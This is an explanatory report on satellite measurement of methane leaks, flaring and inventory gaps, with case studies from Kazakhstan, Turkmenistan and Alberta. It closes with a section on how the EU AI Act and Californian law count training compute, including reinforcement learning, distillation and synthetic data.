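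Researchers have tried to use the pattern among larger leaks to estimate those too small for TROPOMI to detect. Lauvaux and colleagues found that the number of leaks falls with size in the same way almost everywhere. It follows a power law, meaning that each doubling in leak size divides the number of leaks by the same amount. In *Global Tracking and Quantification of Oil and Gas Methane Emissions*, Ehret, De Truchis and colleagues (2021) combined Sentinel-2 images with aircraft and TROPOMI data and found that a single power law fitted leaks from 0.1 to 600 tonnes an hour.

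The exponent of this law, which Lauvaux and colleagues put between 1.9 and 2.3, determines how much methane the smaller leaks release. If the density of leaks falls with the square of their size, an exponent of 2, every tenfold band of sizes contributes the same total. Leaks of 0.25 to 2.5 tonnes an hour, 2.5 to 25 tonnes and 25 to 250 tonnes would each release the same amount. The two smaller bands, which TROPOMI cannot resolve, would together emit twice as much as the largest, which it can, and more than twice as much if the exponent is larger. Lauvaux and colleagues warn that leaks below 100 kg an hour, mostly from equipment working normally, may follow a different pattern.

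Some of the biggest releases are very short. In May 2019 a valve station on a pipeline in northern Mexico released gas at 372 tonnes an hour. *Geostationary satellite observations of extreme and transient methane emissions* compares this rate with the rupture of the Nord Stream pipelines in 2022. Engineers use valve stations to isolate a section of pipe for maintenance or to relieve pressure. Because a geostationary weather satellite stays above the same part of the Earth, researchers could follow the release over time instead of relying on one image a day.

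### The Karaturun blowout

On 9 June 2023, workers drilling an exploration well in the Karaturun East field, in south-western Kazakhstan, lost control of it. The gas caught fire, sending flames 10 metres high, and the ground around the well collapsed into a crater 15 metres wide. Crews pumped in water and stopped the flow with drilling mud on 25 December, according to the Universitat Politècnica de València, whose researchers led the main study of the leak.

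The French company Kayrros was the first to investigate the methane leak in Kazakhstan. Satellites detected methane clouds over the site at least nine times in the month up to 23 July, according to Bloomberg's *Scientists Say They’ve Detected a Huge Methane Leak in Kazakhstan*, and Dutch scientists broadly agreed with the findings. A later study found methane there on 115 occasions between June and December, according to the BBC's *Kazakhstan* (2024).

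Published totals range from 127,000 to 134,000 tonnes, and Optics & Photonics News' *Space Based Tools Characterize Major Gas Leak* gives about 131,000. That averages 27 tonnes an hour over the 199 days from the blowout to the repair, just above what TROPOMI can detect. The leak was strongest in the first weeks, so it must have run below that average for much of the autumn. The researchers needed TROPOMI and the multispectral instruments for frequent coverage, and plume imagers for the smaller flows.

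The well's owner, Buzachi Neft, denied that a substantial amount of methane had escaped. It told the BBC that the well held only a negligible amount of gas, that any methane would have burned on its way out, and that satellites could have mistaken water vapour for methane. It also said the scientists had ignored methane already in the air. It cited outside research in support but did not share it with the BBC. Luis Guanter, who led the university's study, replied that his team had tested for interference from water vapour and smoke and found none. He said that five instruments gave consistent results, and that methane already in the air could not affect the measurements because the method compared each plume with its surroundings.

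The company's strongest argument is probably that the methane burned, since a good flare destroys most of its methane. But in that case there would have been little methane downwind, and the measurements show a great deal. The regional ecology department, which had no obvious reason to side with the satellite researchers, also recorded methane above the legal limit on ten occasions between June and September, and at 50 times the limit in the hours after the blowout.

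National officials were less forthcoming. Asked about the fire in September 2023, the ecology minister said he had not heard of it, according to *Methane Leak in Kazakhstan Last Year Smashed All Negative Records* (Sorbello, 2024). In March 2024, after the well was under control, his deputy said there had been "no release of methane into the atmosphere". A separate official investigation blamed Buzachi Neft for poor supervision of the drilling and a subcontractor for numerous failures. Local inspectors proposed a fine of 362 million tenge, about $770,000.

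If the fine was meant to cover the methane, it comes to about $6 a tonne. Lauvaux and colleagues use an estimate that each tonne does $4,400 of damage through climate change and air pollution, which would put the damage from Karaturun at more than $570 million.

Karaturun is a case of omission, not of someone moving emissions out of the count. Inventories include only the accidents that someone reports, so a compiler who accepted the ministry's account would have entered zero. *Satellite observations reveal extreme methane leakage from a natural gas well blowout*, about a well in Ohio that leaked 120 tonnes an hour in 2018, notes in its abstract that inventories rarely consider accidents, mainly because few measurements of them exist.

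### How often a site leaks

Operators rarely lose control of a well, and most large methane sources are more ordinary. According to the IEA, GHGSat has traced 8.3 million tonnes of methane to individual fossil fuel sites, over 3,000 of them. One study found that coal sites emitted 47% of the time, compared with about 15% for oil and gas sites.

These percentages make a single pass hard to interpret. If an oil and gas site emits 15% of the time, an imager that passes once has a 15% chance of catching it. Five passes at unrelated times raise the chance to 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. For a coal site, five passes give a chance of about 96%. Someone who surveyed both industries with a few passes would correctly conclude that coal mines leak far more often, but would also wrongly conclude that most gas sites never leak.

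A second error makes estimates too high instead of too low. Suppose an imager catches a gas site releasing 1,000 kg an hour, and an analyst assumes it does so all year. If the site emits only 15% of the time, the estimate is almost seven times the real average of 150 kg an hour. Only repeated visits can correct for both errors, which is one reason Carbon Mapper concentrates on sources it repeatedly finds emitting.

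Between August 2024 and January 2026, Tanager-1 identified about 200 highly persistent sources at oil and gas sites in 18 countries. Pipeline leaks accounted for almost 40% of the emissions from these sources, followed by flares and storage tanks. In the American camera survey, by contrast, tanks made up nine tenths of the sightings. That survey looked at production sites, where crews would have seen few long-distance pipelines.

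Carbon Mapper's *Global Data to Drive Local Methane Action* (2026) estimates that ten of the worst persistent sources together release more than 228,000 tonnes a year. The gas is worth about $71 million, which would cover 60% of the repairs if they cost $520 a tonne. Lauvaux and colleagues had been more optimistic. They averaged three cost models and found that operators in most of the countries they studied would save money by eliminating ultra-emitters. The saving would be roughly $250 a tonne in the United States, though in Iran it would cost them about $60 a tonne. Carbon Mapper notes that actual costs vary and may be much lower, and the cost models disagree widely, so repairing a big leak may not always pay for itself.

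Waste sites can also be very large point sources. In GHGSat's figures for 2025, summarised by SpaceQ (2026), they averaged more than 1,000 kg of methane an hour, compared with nearly 400 for oil and gas. Carbon Mapper calculates that in Turkey, Argentina, Chile and Malaysia, three landfills or dumps in each country produce between 19% and 36% of national emissions from solid waste. Both organisations supply satellite methane data, so they have an interest in showing how much it reveals, but others can repeat the observations fairly easily.

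### MethaneSAT's forty-five regions

Point-source imagers miss small leaks, and TROPOMI blurs them together. MethaneSAT was built to measure both the large plumes and the remaining, spread-out emissions in one pass. EDF lost contact with it in June 2025, after about 15 months in orbit. MethaneSAT results published in February 2026 cover 45 oil and gas regions that together account for half the world's onshore production.

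Overall, measured emissions were 50% higher than in the EPA's inventory and EDGAR, a global inventory built largely from emission factors. They were three times the inventory figure in basins where gas makes up at least 20% of the energy produced, but 30% lower than the inventory figure in basins that produce mainly oil. If both figures are averages weighted by emissions, the inventories must have assigned about a third of the total to the gas-rich basins (3 × 0.35 + 0.7 × 0.65 ≈ 1.5), whereas their measured share would be about 70%. A government that used the inventories to decide where to send inspectors would rank the basins in the wrong order.

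By estimates from MethaneSAT data, 40% of the methane from the production-only parts of eight American basins also came from areas that accounted for less than 7% of production. Many of these areas contain old wells that yield very little. Their owners earn little from each well and have less reason to maintain it, though satellite data cannot confirm this explanation.

These are the organisation's own findings, from an update on its website, and Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution* describes them as an initial assessment. Two narrower sets of results have been peer-reviewed, one on plumes by Guanter and colleagues and one on regional totals for six areas by Williams and colleagues. The second paper estimates emissions of 408 tonnes an hour for the Permian (95% confidence interval 303 to 516) and 30 for California's San Joaquin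 basin (20 to 41). It also finds that EDGAR and the EPA's inventory consistently underestimate emissions from individual counties and districts. It does not test the global claim, the threefold gap in gas basins or the surprising result for oil basins. Until the full analysis appears, the safest conclusion from MethaneSAT is that inventories were too low in the few regions that paper covers.

EDF, which campaigns for methane rules, ran the satellite and employs many of the people who wrote both papers. Peer review reduces the concern about bias but does not remove it. Results from TROPOMI, which EDF does not run, also suggest that inventories underestimate methane emissions from American oil and gas.

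A low average emission rate can hide large releases. Guanter and colleagues report that on 5 September 2024, MethaneSAT recorded a short-lived release of more than 100 tonnes an hour in the Appalachian basin, which has one of the lowest emission rates per unit of gas anywhere. An aerial survey a day later might have missed it.

### National reports that were too low, and too high

The Salata Institute's *Worldwide Inference of National Methane Emissions by Inversion of Satellite Observations* (2025) gives the most complete comparison with official figures. It is a brief on a study in *Nature Communications* by James East, Daniel Jacob and colleagues, who used the emissions that countries had reported to the UN climate convention as a starting estimate and adjusted them to fit TROPOMI's measurements for 2023. For the few countries that don't report, they used the IPCC's Tier 1 method.

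Human-made methane emissions worldwide were estimated at 375 million tonnes, with a range of 299 to 392 million, which is 15% above the 326 million in official reports. Part of the difference may come from sources that countries don't consistently have to count. The higher total includes 24 million tonnes from hydroelectric reservoirs, where flooded vegetation rots without oxygen, and 26 million from various minor sources. The gap for oil and gas was 32%. The estimate was more than 50% above the official total for 44 countries and at least 23% below it for another quarter of the countries.

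The table shows some of the largest differences. The brief gives some of them as changes, from which the missing figures follow by arithmetic.

| Country and sector | Reported (million tonnes) | Satellite-based, 2023 (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, oil and gas | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| India, waste | 2.8 | 6.1 |
| China, coal | 21.2 | 14.0 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo, waste | 5.9 | 1.9 |

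The US figure is very close to the one in Alvarez and colleagues' comparison for 2015, although the two are eight years apart and come from different kinds of instruments.

Russia's national total had one of the biggest downward corrections, although its oil and gas figure was about right. According to the brief, the uncertainty for that sector is large, and other satellite studies have produced higher estimates. Russia also had the most ultra-emitters by weight of methane in Lauvaux and colleagues' survey, so it is hard to tell whether its oil and gas report is accurate.

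China's inventory overestimates methane from coal. East and colleagues think their result fits a move towards surface mines, which release less methane per tonne because coal near the surface has already lost much of its gas. If the official calculation still used emission factors from deep mines, it became outdated as the industry changed for its own reasons, and the error ran in an unusual direction, making the inventory too high. Abandoned mines in southern China have partly offset the fall in emissions. They still emit methane, but an inventory that multiplies coal output by an emission factor counts their emissions as zero.

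Overestimates like these are evidence against the idea that governments simply report as little as they can get away with. A country trying to look clean would be unlikely to overstate its coal methane by 7 million tonnes. It could have another motive, since a high starting figure makes later cuts look bigger, but an outdated emission factor is enough to explain the error.

The comparison has a weakness that comes from its starting point. Where TROPOMI has many clear observations, the final estimate depends mostly on the measurements, and where it has few, the estimate stays near the official report. In simplified form,

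$$\text{estimate} = \text{report} + k \times (\text{true emissions} - \text{report})$$

where *k* runs from 0, when the satellite contributes nothing, to 1, when it settles the matter. Take a country that reports 2 million tonnes and really emits 4 million. If *k* is 0.5, the method gives 3 million, and half the error survives. If *k* is near 0, the method returns 2 million, which looks like confirmation and isn't. This happened with coal in Indonesia, the world's second-largest producer, where cloudy skies leave so few observations that East and colleagues could not correct the low official figure at all.

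Satellites also can't yet detect most small leaks individually. According to the ground sensors in the IEA's comparison, most of the methane came from leaks below 100 kg an hour, which is about the smallest leak Tanager-1 can detect. An area-mapping satellite can include those leaks in a regional total, but a regulator still needs someone on the ground to find which valve to fix.

### What governments did with the findings

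Detecting a methane plume by satellite reduces emissions only if someone tells the operator and the operator fixes the leak. The International Methane Emissions Observatory, part of the UN Environment Programme, keeps a public database of plumes and alerts governments and companies when satellites detect a large release at one of their sites. As of late 2025, governments and companies had not answered most of these alerts, which they can ignore without penalty.

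The United States designed a stronger system, the EPA's Super Emitter Program. Outside groups approved by the agency can report releases above 100 kg an hour, and the EPA passes the reports to the operator, who has to investigate. According to MethaneSAT, the Trump administration has put on hold the set of federal methane regulations that includes this programme. SpaceQ reports that the government has also delayed a charge on waste methane. Colorado and California have gone ahead with their own requirements, Canada is putting federal rules into effect, and the EU is beginning to implement the methane regulation it adopted in 2024.

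Satellites can help show whether such rules work. MethaneSAT measured less than half as much methane per unit of gas on the New Mexico side of the Delaware basin, which has strict rules, as on the Texas side, where state rules are weak. The two sides share much of their geology, which makes this a better comparison than most. Companies, well ages and pipeline capacity may still differ across the state line, and without measurements from before New Mexico's rules took effect, nobody can say how much of the difference the rules caused. The earlier aircraft survey also makes the result harder to interpret because it found a loss rate near 10% in New Mexico, although it took place in different years and used a different method.

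Official totals have been harder to change. Gizmodo reported that MethaneSAT's figure for the Permian differed from the government's and that the EPA had not said whether it planned to update its data. When the EPA did raise its estimate for gathering, it relied on field teams' measurements, which suit an inventory better than a satellite's regional total because they yield an average for each kind of source. Satellite measurements of individual accidents would be easier to use than regional totals, since a compiler could add each as a separate line.

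Kazakhstan has had opportunities to add one for Karaturun. In December 2023, while crews were still trying to close the well, it joined the Global Methane Pledge, a voluntary agreement to cut methane emissions 30% by 2030. Its national inventory report for 1990 to 2023, a period that includes the blowout, puts methane emissions almost 41% below their 1990 level, according to recycle.kz's *In Kazakhstan, methane emissions have decreased by almost 41%*.

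## Methane emissions that moved out of the count

Nearly all the missing methane described so far was left out of the count from the start. In a few cases, though, methane may have moved from somewhere people counted it to somewhere they didn't.

A case is displacement if the counted activity fell, an uncounted one rose, and the measure was the reason. If the shift happened for some other reason, it is drift, and if the uncounted emissions had been there all along, it is omission. The reason is usually the hardest part to establish, because satellites and sales records show what companies did but rarely why.

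### Flares that go out

Flaring is easy to watch from space because it glows. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, says researchers use VIIRS, an instrument on its satellites, to record each flare's location, intensity and duration. According to the World Bank's *2026 Global Gas Flaring Tracker Report*, which draws on such data, global flaring rose for the third year in a row in 2025, to 167 billion cubic metres of gas. An unlit flare adds nothing to that total, although all its gas escapes unburned.

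A falling flare count can therefore mean that companies captured the gas or that they vented it. In the United States, flaring fell by 7% in 2025, and the World Bank attributes much of the drop to a new pipeline in the Permian Basin. Kazakhstan has cut flaring by 87% since 2012, which the World Bank attributes to regulation and investment. Both are good explanations, but flare counts can't confirm them.

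Inventories also undercount methane from flares, because compilers assume that flares burn 98% of it, which is too high. In *Science* in 2022, Genevieve Plant and colleagues used aircraft to sample the air over three regions that do more than 80% of US flaring, and combined the results with surveys of how many flares were unlit. They found that flares destroyed only 91.1% of the methane (95% confidence interval 90.2 to 91.8). Out of every 100 tonnes, 8.9 escaped instead of the assumed 2, about four and a half times as much. The University of Michigan's *Fugitive Emissions from Flaring*, a fact sheet on the study, rounds this to a fivefold gap, 0.49 million tonnes a year against an assumed 0.1 million. Unlit flares and poor combustion in lit ones contributed comparable amounts.

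Plant told AIChE, the chemical engineers' institute, that flares across the country release about 0.6 million tonnes of methane a year, or 4% to 10% of the oil and gas industry's emissions of the gas. By that estimate, flares release a little under half a million tonnes more than officially assumed, which is roughly a tenth of the gap that Alvarez and colleagues found for 2015.

Most of this looks like neglect. *Origins of Oil and Gas Sector Methane Emissions* describes a ground follow-up to an aerial survey that identified 360 possible flares. Only 19 had detectable emissions, and eleven of those were unlit. The 19 made up about 4% of the sources in the survey but were its third-largest contributor of methane. S&P Global reported on a year of repeated flights over flares in the Permian, in which more than half of the malfunctioning flares kept malfunctioning and about a quarter never worked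 properly. An operator trying to avoid a rule on flaring would have little reason to leave flares half-working for a year. Inventories omitted the extra methane because they assumed the flares worked.

### Turkmenistan's dark flares

The best-known candidate for a real switch from flaring to venting is the Caspian coast of Turkmenistan. In *Satellites Detect Abatable Super-Emissions in One of the World's Largest Methane Hotspot Regions*, Irakulis-Loitxate, Guanter and colleagues (2022) searched about 21,500 square kilometres for large plumes between January 2017 and November 2020. They found 29 sources that each released more than 1,800 kg of methane an hour, and 24 of them were unlit flares.

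Flaring, the counted activity, fell by more than 90% by volume in these fields between 2012 and 2020. Venting seems to have risen, at least at the end of the period. The team detected 161 plumes in 2018 and 339 in 2020, an increase that remained after they allowed for cloudy days. Oil and gas output from the same fields fell by nearly a fifth over those two years. At three sites, the team observed a flame early in the period and methane after the flame had gone. At one of these, the flame disappeared in July 2018 and the plumes began a year later. At least six other sources had burned gas earlier.

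Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues think the pattern suggests that less flaring caused more venting, and they warn against penalising flaring without controlling venting. But the pattern doesn't show that a measure caused the change. Turkmen rules prohibit both continuous venting and continuous flaring, so an operator who put out a flame and vented the gas instead was no more compliant than before, though harder to catch. Older satellite images show similar plumes in these fields as far back as 1987, and at least 15 of the 29 sources were active before 2017.

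The team found all the sources in fields run by two state companies and none in fields run by the five foreign companies in the area. Old equipment and cheap gas could explain this without any intent to hide emissions. Aris (2026), in *Turkmenistan starts plugging its methane mega-leaks*, attributes years of inaction to gas that was cheap enough to waste. He reports that Turkmenistan has stopped eight very large leaks after alerts from the UN.

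Some economists and political scientists expect deliberate switching from flaring to venting to be common. The 2035 Initiative's *Regulations are failing to manage methane from oil production* summarises a 2020 paper by Raphael Calel and Paasha Mahdavi, who argue that bans on flaring may encourage companies to vent. Mahdavi told his university's news service that such policies can look successful because less gas burns, even though producers may be venting it instead.

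*A Low-Cost Policy for Reducing Methane Emissions* (Benini, Dotti and colleagues, 2025) explains why firms have a motive to vent gas instead of flaring it. A regulator can check flaring from satellites, aircraft or the ground. Venting is harder to measure and to trace to one company, and proving that staff did it on purpose is harder still. The paper models what profit-seeking firms would do, so it can't show how many firms acted on that motive.

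A rule against flaring could lose its climate benefit if companies vented even a small share of the gas instead. Guerin, Ho and colleagues, in *Lessons for Regulating Flaring and Venting*, calculate that a cubic metre of flared gas warms the climate as much as 2.6 kg of carbon dioxide, and a vented cubic metre as much as 17.1 kg. If a rule stops companies flaring 100 cubic metres, it avoids the equivalent of 260 kg of carbon dioxide. If they vent 15 of those cubic metres and sell the rest, the vented gas adds 15 × 17.1 ≈ 257 kg, which cancels nearly all of the benefit. These figures count methane as 28 times as strong as carbon dioxide. With the factor of 86 that scientists use for a 20-year period, venting about 6 cubic metres would cancel the benefit.

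### A cleaner test in Alberta

Guerin and colleagues also describe the clearest case of displacement, although the gas first moved the other way, from venting to flaring. In 2013 the energy regulator in Alberta, Canada, set up a panel to investigate bad smells near Peace River. The panel recommended tight limits, and a ban on venting there began in May 2014, followed by limits on flaring in April 2017. Companies hadn't expected the rules, and similar sites nearby didn't have to follow them.

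Venting in Peace River, the regulated area, fell by 97%, but companies there flared more while only the venting ban was in force. After the second set of rules, flaring there fell by 84% but rose substantially at the unregulated sites nearby. Because the rules came as a surprise and in two steps, it's reasonable to conclude that they caused at least the switch from venting to flaring inside Peace River.

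The evidence for movement across the boundary is weaker. It comes from comparing annual volumes in the two areas, but gas production was growing in the unregulated area, which could have raised flaring there anyway. Oil prices also fell soon after the venting ban and may have caused some of the 30% drop in Peace River's oil output that followed.

All of this gas was still counted, however. Companies across Alberta must report both flaring and venting every month, and they face penalties for false reports. Guerin and colleagues could trace the gas that escaped the rule only because the province counted gas whether or not the rule covered it. The first switch was also probably good for the climate, since by their factors flaring a cubic metre of gas does less than a sixth of the damage of venting it.

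### Flames behind a wall

Colorado banned routine flaring in 2020, and over the following years operators replaced open flares with enclosed burners, tall cylinders that hide the flame by burning the gas at the bottom. Andrew Klooster of the campaign group Earthworks said in Gas Outlook's *Colorado natural gas flaring occurs out of public view* that he couldn't recall seeing a traditional flare at a Colorado production site in the past couple of years.

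Enclosed flames are hard to see from space too. Between 2012 and 2023, companies in western Canada reported about 2.3 times as much flaring as satellite estimates from VIIRS suggested. Most of the missing flares were too small for the satellites to detect, but enclosed burners hid about 17% of the reported total.

Colorado's own figures come from company reports, so they still include a flame after a wall is built around it. The industry reported flaring and venting 2,589 million cubic feet of gas in 2021 and 671 million in 2023. But the reports don't establish how well the burners work. Regulators generally assume that burners destroy 95% to 98% of the gas, but the state requires a test only when a burner is new and every five years after that. One burner destroyed 69.6% of its gas in a 2020 test, and another destroyed 67% in a 2023 test. A burner that destroys 69.6% releases about 15 times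 as much methane as one that destroys 98%.

Opponents of the permits chose those two examples because they were failures, so the examples are weak evidence about the typical burner. Earthworks recorded 352 pollution events in Colorado from 2022 to 2024 and blamed inefficient enclosed burners for 98 of them, though it concedes that its videos can't measure efficiency. It also gives the innocent reason for the switch, that a wall shields the flame from the wind and should allow a cleaner burn. The EPA has twice told the state to reconsider whether its permits require enough monitoring. A state spokesman replied that the rulings covered a narrow set of burners and that the EPA had not disputed the 98% figure.

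The reported volume fell, perhaps because of the ban. Nobody has shown that unburned methane rose, or that companies built walls to hide it.

### Wells that change owners

A company can also cut its published emissions by selling the wells that cause them. If it owns two fields that each emit 10,000 tonnes of methane a year and sells one, its published total halves, but the two fields still emit 20,000 tonnes. If the buyer publishes nothing, the other 10,000 tonnes don't appear in either company's report. The sale doesn't change national inventories, which count emissions regardless of who owns the wells.

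*Transferred emissions* (Environmental Defense Fund, 2022) examined how often this might happen by comparing the climate commitments of buyers and sellers in oil and gas deals from January 2017 to December 2021. It counted 298 deals, worth $144.9 billion, that moved assets away from companies with flaring commitments. According to Nexus Media News, it also counted 211 deals that moved assets away from companies with methane goals and 155 away from companies with net-zero pledges. The same deal can appear in more than one group, so adding the counts would overstate the total.

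Deals that weakened environmental commitments rose from 10% of all deals in 2018 to 15% in 2021. The share could rise this much even if no company sold wells to clean up its image. If buyers and sellers meet at random and 11% of companies have a pledge, about 0.11 × 0.89 = 10% of deals will move wells from a company with a pledge to one without. If 18% have a pledge, the share is about 0.18 × 0.82 = 15%. Many companies made pledges in those years, so the growth in pledges alone probably explains some of the rise.

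A field's emissions after a sale matter more than who signed a pledge. Nexus Media News reports that flaring at the Umuechem oil field in Nigeria rose above its earlier maximum after a sale. Satellites can detect flaring whoever owns the field, so they still recorded what the seller no longer had to report. A methane leak below the detection limit might go unnoticed. In a 2023 follow-up, Environmental Defense Fund reported case studies in which sales to less committed owners "can correspond with" higher emissions, a cautious claim about selected examples. Fields also leak more as they age under any owner, so a rise after a sale doesn't prove that the new owner is worse.

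Companies sell assets to raise money for new projects, repay debt or pay dividends, as Environmental Defense Fund acknowledges, and also to move emissions off their books. The deal data don't distinguish between these reasons, so the claim that climate targets caused the sales remains unproven. Whatever the motive, emissions drop out of company reports whenever a buyer stops publishing them, because the seller's total falls and the unreported total rises.

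### Coal, gas and the break-even leak

Replacing coal with gas in power stations may be the largest shift of this kind. Gas emits less carbon dioxide than coal when it burns, so emissions at the chimney fall, but producing more gas releases more methane from wells and pipelines. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University, many analysts used to expect gas to cause only half as much warming as coal, but that is now far less clear because methane emissions are poorly understood.

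The break-even leak rate is the share of gas that must escape for gas to be as bad for the climate as coal. A modern gas plant typically emits about 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of electricity and a coal plant about 0.9 kg, so switching from coal to gas saves about 0.5 kg. Burning 1 kg of methane makes 2.75 kg of carbon dioxide, so the gas plant burns 0.4 ÷ 2.75 ≈ 0.145 kg of methane per kilowatt-hour.

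Methane lasts only about nine years in the air, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. Over 20 years, a kilogram of methane warms the climate about 86 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide, and over 100 years about 28 times. On the 20-year measure, the leak that cancels the saving is

$$\frac{0.5}{86} \approx 0.0058\ \text{kg per kilowatt-hour}$$

As a share of all the gas produced, both burned and leaked, that is

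$$\frac{0.0058}{0.145 + 0.0058} \approx 3.8\%$$

On the 100-year measure, the cancelling leak is 0.5 ÷ 28 ≈ 0.018 kg, which gives a leak rate of about 11%. The result also depends on which plants and which coal mine are compared, since mines release methane too.

| Assumptions | Break-even leak rate, 20 years | Break-even leak rate, 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Modern gas plant against coal, as above | 3.8% | 11% |
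| Older gas plant, 0.5 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| As in the first row, with coal mines releasing 3 kg of methane per tonne and 0.45 kg of coal per kilowatt-hour | 4.7% | 12% |

The EPA's loss rate of 1.01% and the 2.95% from Sherwin's aircraft survey are below 3.8%, the rate at which gas and coal warm the climate equally over 20 years, so gas is better than coal on average. But over 20 years, a 1.01% leak leaves gas with about three quarters of the advantage it gets from emitting less CO2 than coal when burned, and a 2.95% leak leaves it with only about a quarter. New Mexico's rate of nearly 10% would make gas much worse than coal over 20 years and slightly better over 100. That comparison makes gas look worse than it is, because oil wells inflate New Mexico's loss rate.

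When power companies switched from coal to gas, the counted emissions fell and the undercounted ones rose. In the United States, they switched mainly because shale gas was cheap, and the country has never had a national price on carbon dioxide. They would have switched regardless of the methane inventory, so the American case is mostly drift. Europe's emissions trading system is a better candidate for displacement. Power stations there need permits for their carbon dioxide, but not for methane that leaks from gas wells abroad. Wherever the permit price led a power company to replace coal with imported gas, the measure itself moved emissions outside its boundary, even if the company only wanted the cheaper fuel.

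## What EU and US state laws count as training compute

Europe's carbon permits cover emissions from a power station's chimney but not from the gas well, and compute thresholds have similar gaps. EU and Californian law require developers to count the compute for post-training, including reinforcement learning, along with pre-training, so the text contradicts critics' claim that the thresholds stop at pre-training. The compute a model uses after release does not count, and no rule measures the scaffold around the model. Developers may also leave out some compute used before release that clearly makes a model more capable, most importantly the compute used to train a larger model whose answers the new model learns from.

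### The EU's list

The AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Under an explanatory recital, this includes computation for any activity intended to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has produced, such as worked solutions to maths problems.

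The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give practical instructions for counting training compute. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

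The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to a model's capabilities. It gives examples of compute to include and exclude, and it may change the exclusions as the technology develops.

| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer threw away | Yes |
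| Training existing models whose weights the developer merged or started from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Training reward models, which score outputs during reinforcement learning | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests that only diagnose | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something | No |

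The general rule excludes failed experiments because a discarded experiment adds nothing to the model itself. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because a developer may not be able to tell it apart from other text on the internet. It gives no reason for excluding parent models.

The EU uses a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, to identify general-purpose models, whose developers must have technical documentation and a copyright policy. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the consultation draft suggested 10²². The Commission raised the figure because academics and non-profit researchers had developed several of its reference models below 10²³, and it did not consider those models representative of the ones the Act should cover.

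For the 10²³ test, developers count only the operations that directly update the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. A model can therefore have two training-compute figures, a narrower one for the 10²³ test and a broader one for the 10²⁵ test.

### Crossing the threshold after pre-training

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In training, the computer then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. For a large "dense" model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the Commission therefore accepts the approximation

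$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. A dense model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 9 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

which is below the threshold. If the developer then spends 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, and the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk.

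This result is uncertain because the Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%. If the developer reports 1.05 × 10²⁵, the true total could be anywhere from about 7.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵. The margin is about 3.2 × 10²⁴ in each direction, more than twice the reinforcement learning compute that put the model over the threshold. A second team could estimate the same run at 8.1 × 10²⁴, stay within the margin and conclude that it didn't need to notify the Commission. In principle, any model whose true total lies between about 7 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ could be estimated as above or below the threshold.

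Developers must use their best judgement and document their assumptions, and they may not use the margin just to choose the lower number. But a regulator would find it hard to prove that an estimate inside the margin was dishonest.

Developers should estimate the final total before pre-training starts, and if it reaches the threshold they must notify the Commission within two weeks. A developer who planned the reinforcement learning from the start would notify before pre-training, while one who decided on it later would have two weeks from that decision. The Commission asks for the figure to two significant digits, though a 30% margin hardly supports that precision.

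A developer can argue in its notification that its model does not match the most advanced ones despite its compute. The developer bears the burden of proof and cannot use planned safeguards as an argument. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case.

The rules are less clear on whether reinforcement learning after release counts. The recital covers only work done "prior to deployment", but the Commission treats later development by the same company as part of the same model and expects developers to monitor their total compute throughout the model's life. A developer that keeps training a released model would be safer counting the extra compute.

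### Distillation and synthetic data

Suppose a company has used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a parent model with a trillion parameters. It wants a smaller model that is cheaper to run, so it trains a student with 50 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The student's own training takes 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰ parameters) × (1.5 × 10¹³ tokens) = 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The parent model generated one trillion of those tokens. Generating text requires only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the parent used 2 × 10¹² × 10¹² = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the company keeps the data private, the student's count is 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. This count excludes the 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train the parent.

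If the parent instead writes ten trillion tokens and the company keeps the best tenth, the student sees as much data as before, but the count rises to 2.45 × 10²⁵ FLOP because generating the tokens took 2 × 10²⁵. Discarded samples can therefore add more to the count than the samples the student trains on. If the company published all ten trillion tokens, the count would fall back to 4.5 × 10²⁴ because compute for public synthetic data is exempt, yet the student would be just as capable. Publishing data for this reason would be a clear case of displacement, but there is no evidence that any company has done it.

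The compute behind the private data is also hard to count. A company that generates the data on its own chips can measure the compute, but one that buys answers from another company's model usually has to guess, because it knows neither the model's size nor how many operations each answer took.

The Commission's view of what counts as one model makes it less clear whether the parent's compute is excluded. The Commission treats everything a company does downstream of a large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation among the techniques that make models hard to separate. If the student were a later stage of the parent, the total would already include the parent's compute. But a student with its own pre-training run looks more like a separate model, so the company in the example would probably report 6.5 × 10²⁴.

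The parent model has its own compute count, and the threshold applies to it directly if the company sells access to it. The case is less clear if the company uses the parent only internally. The Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and the Commission includes internal use only if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. It is debatable whether using the parent to train a commercial student model is "essential" in this sense.

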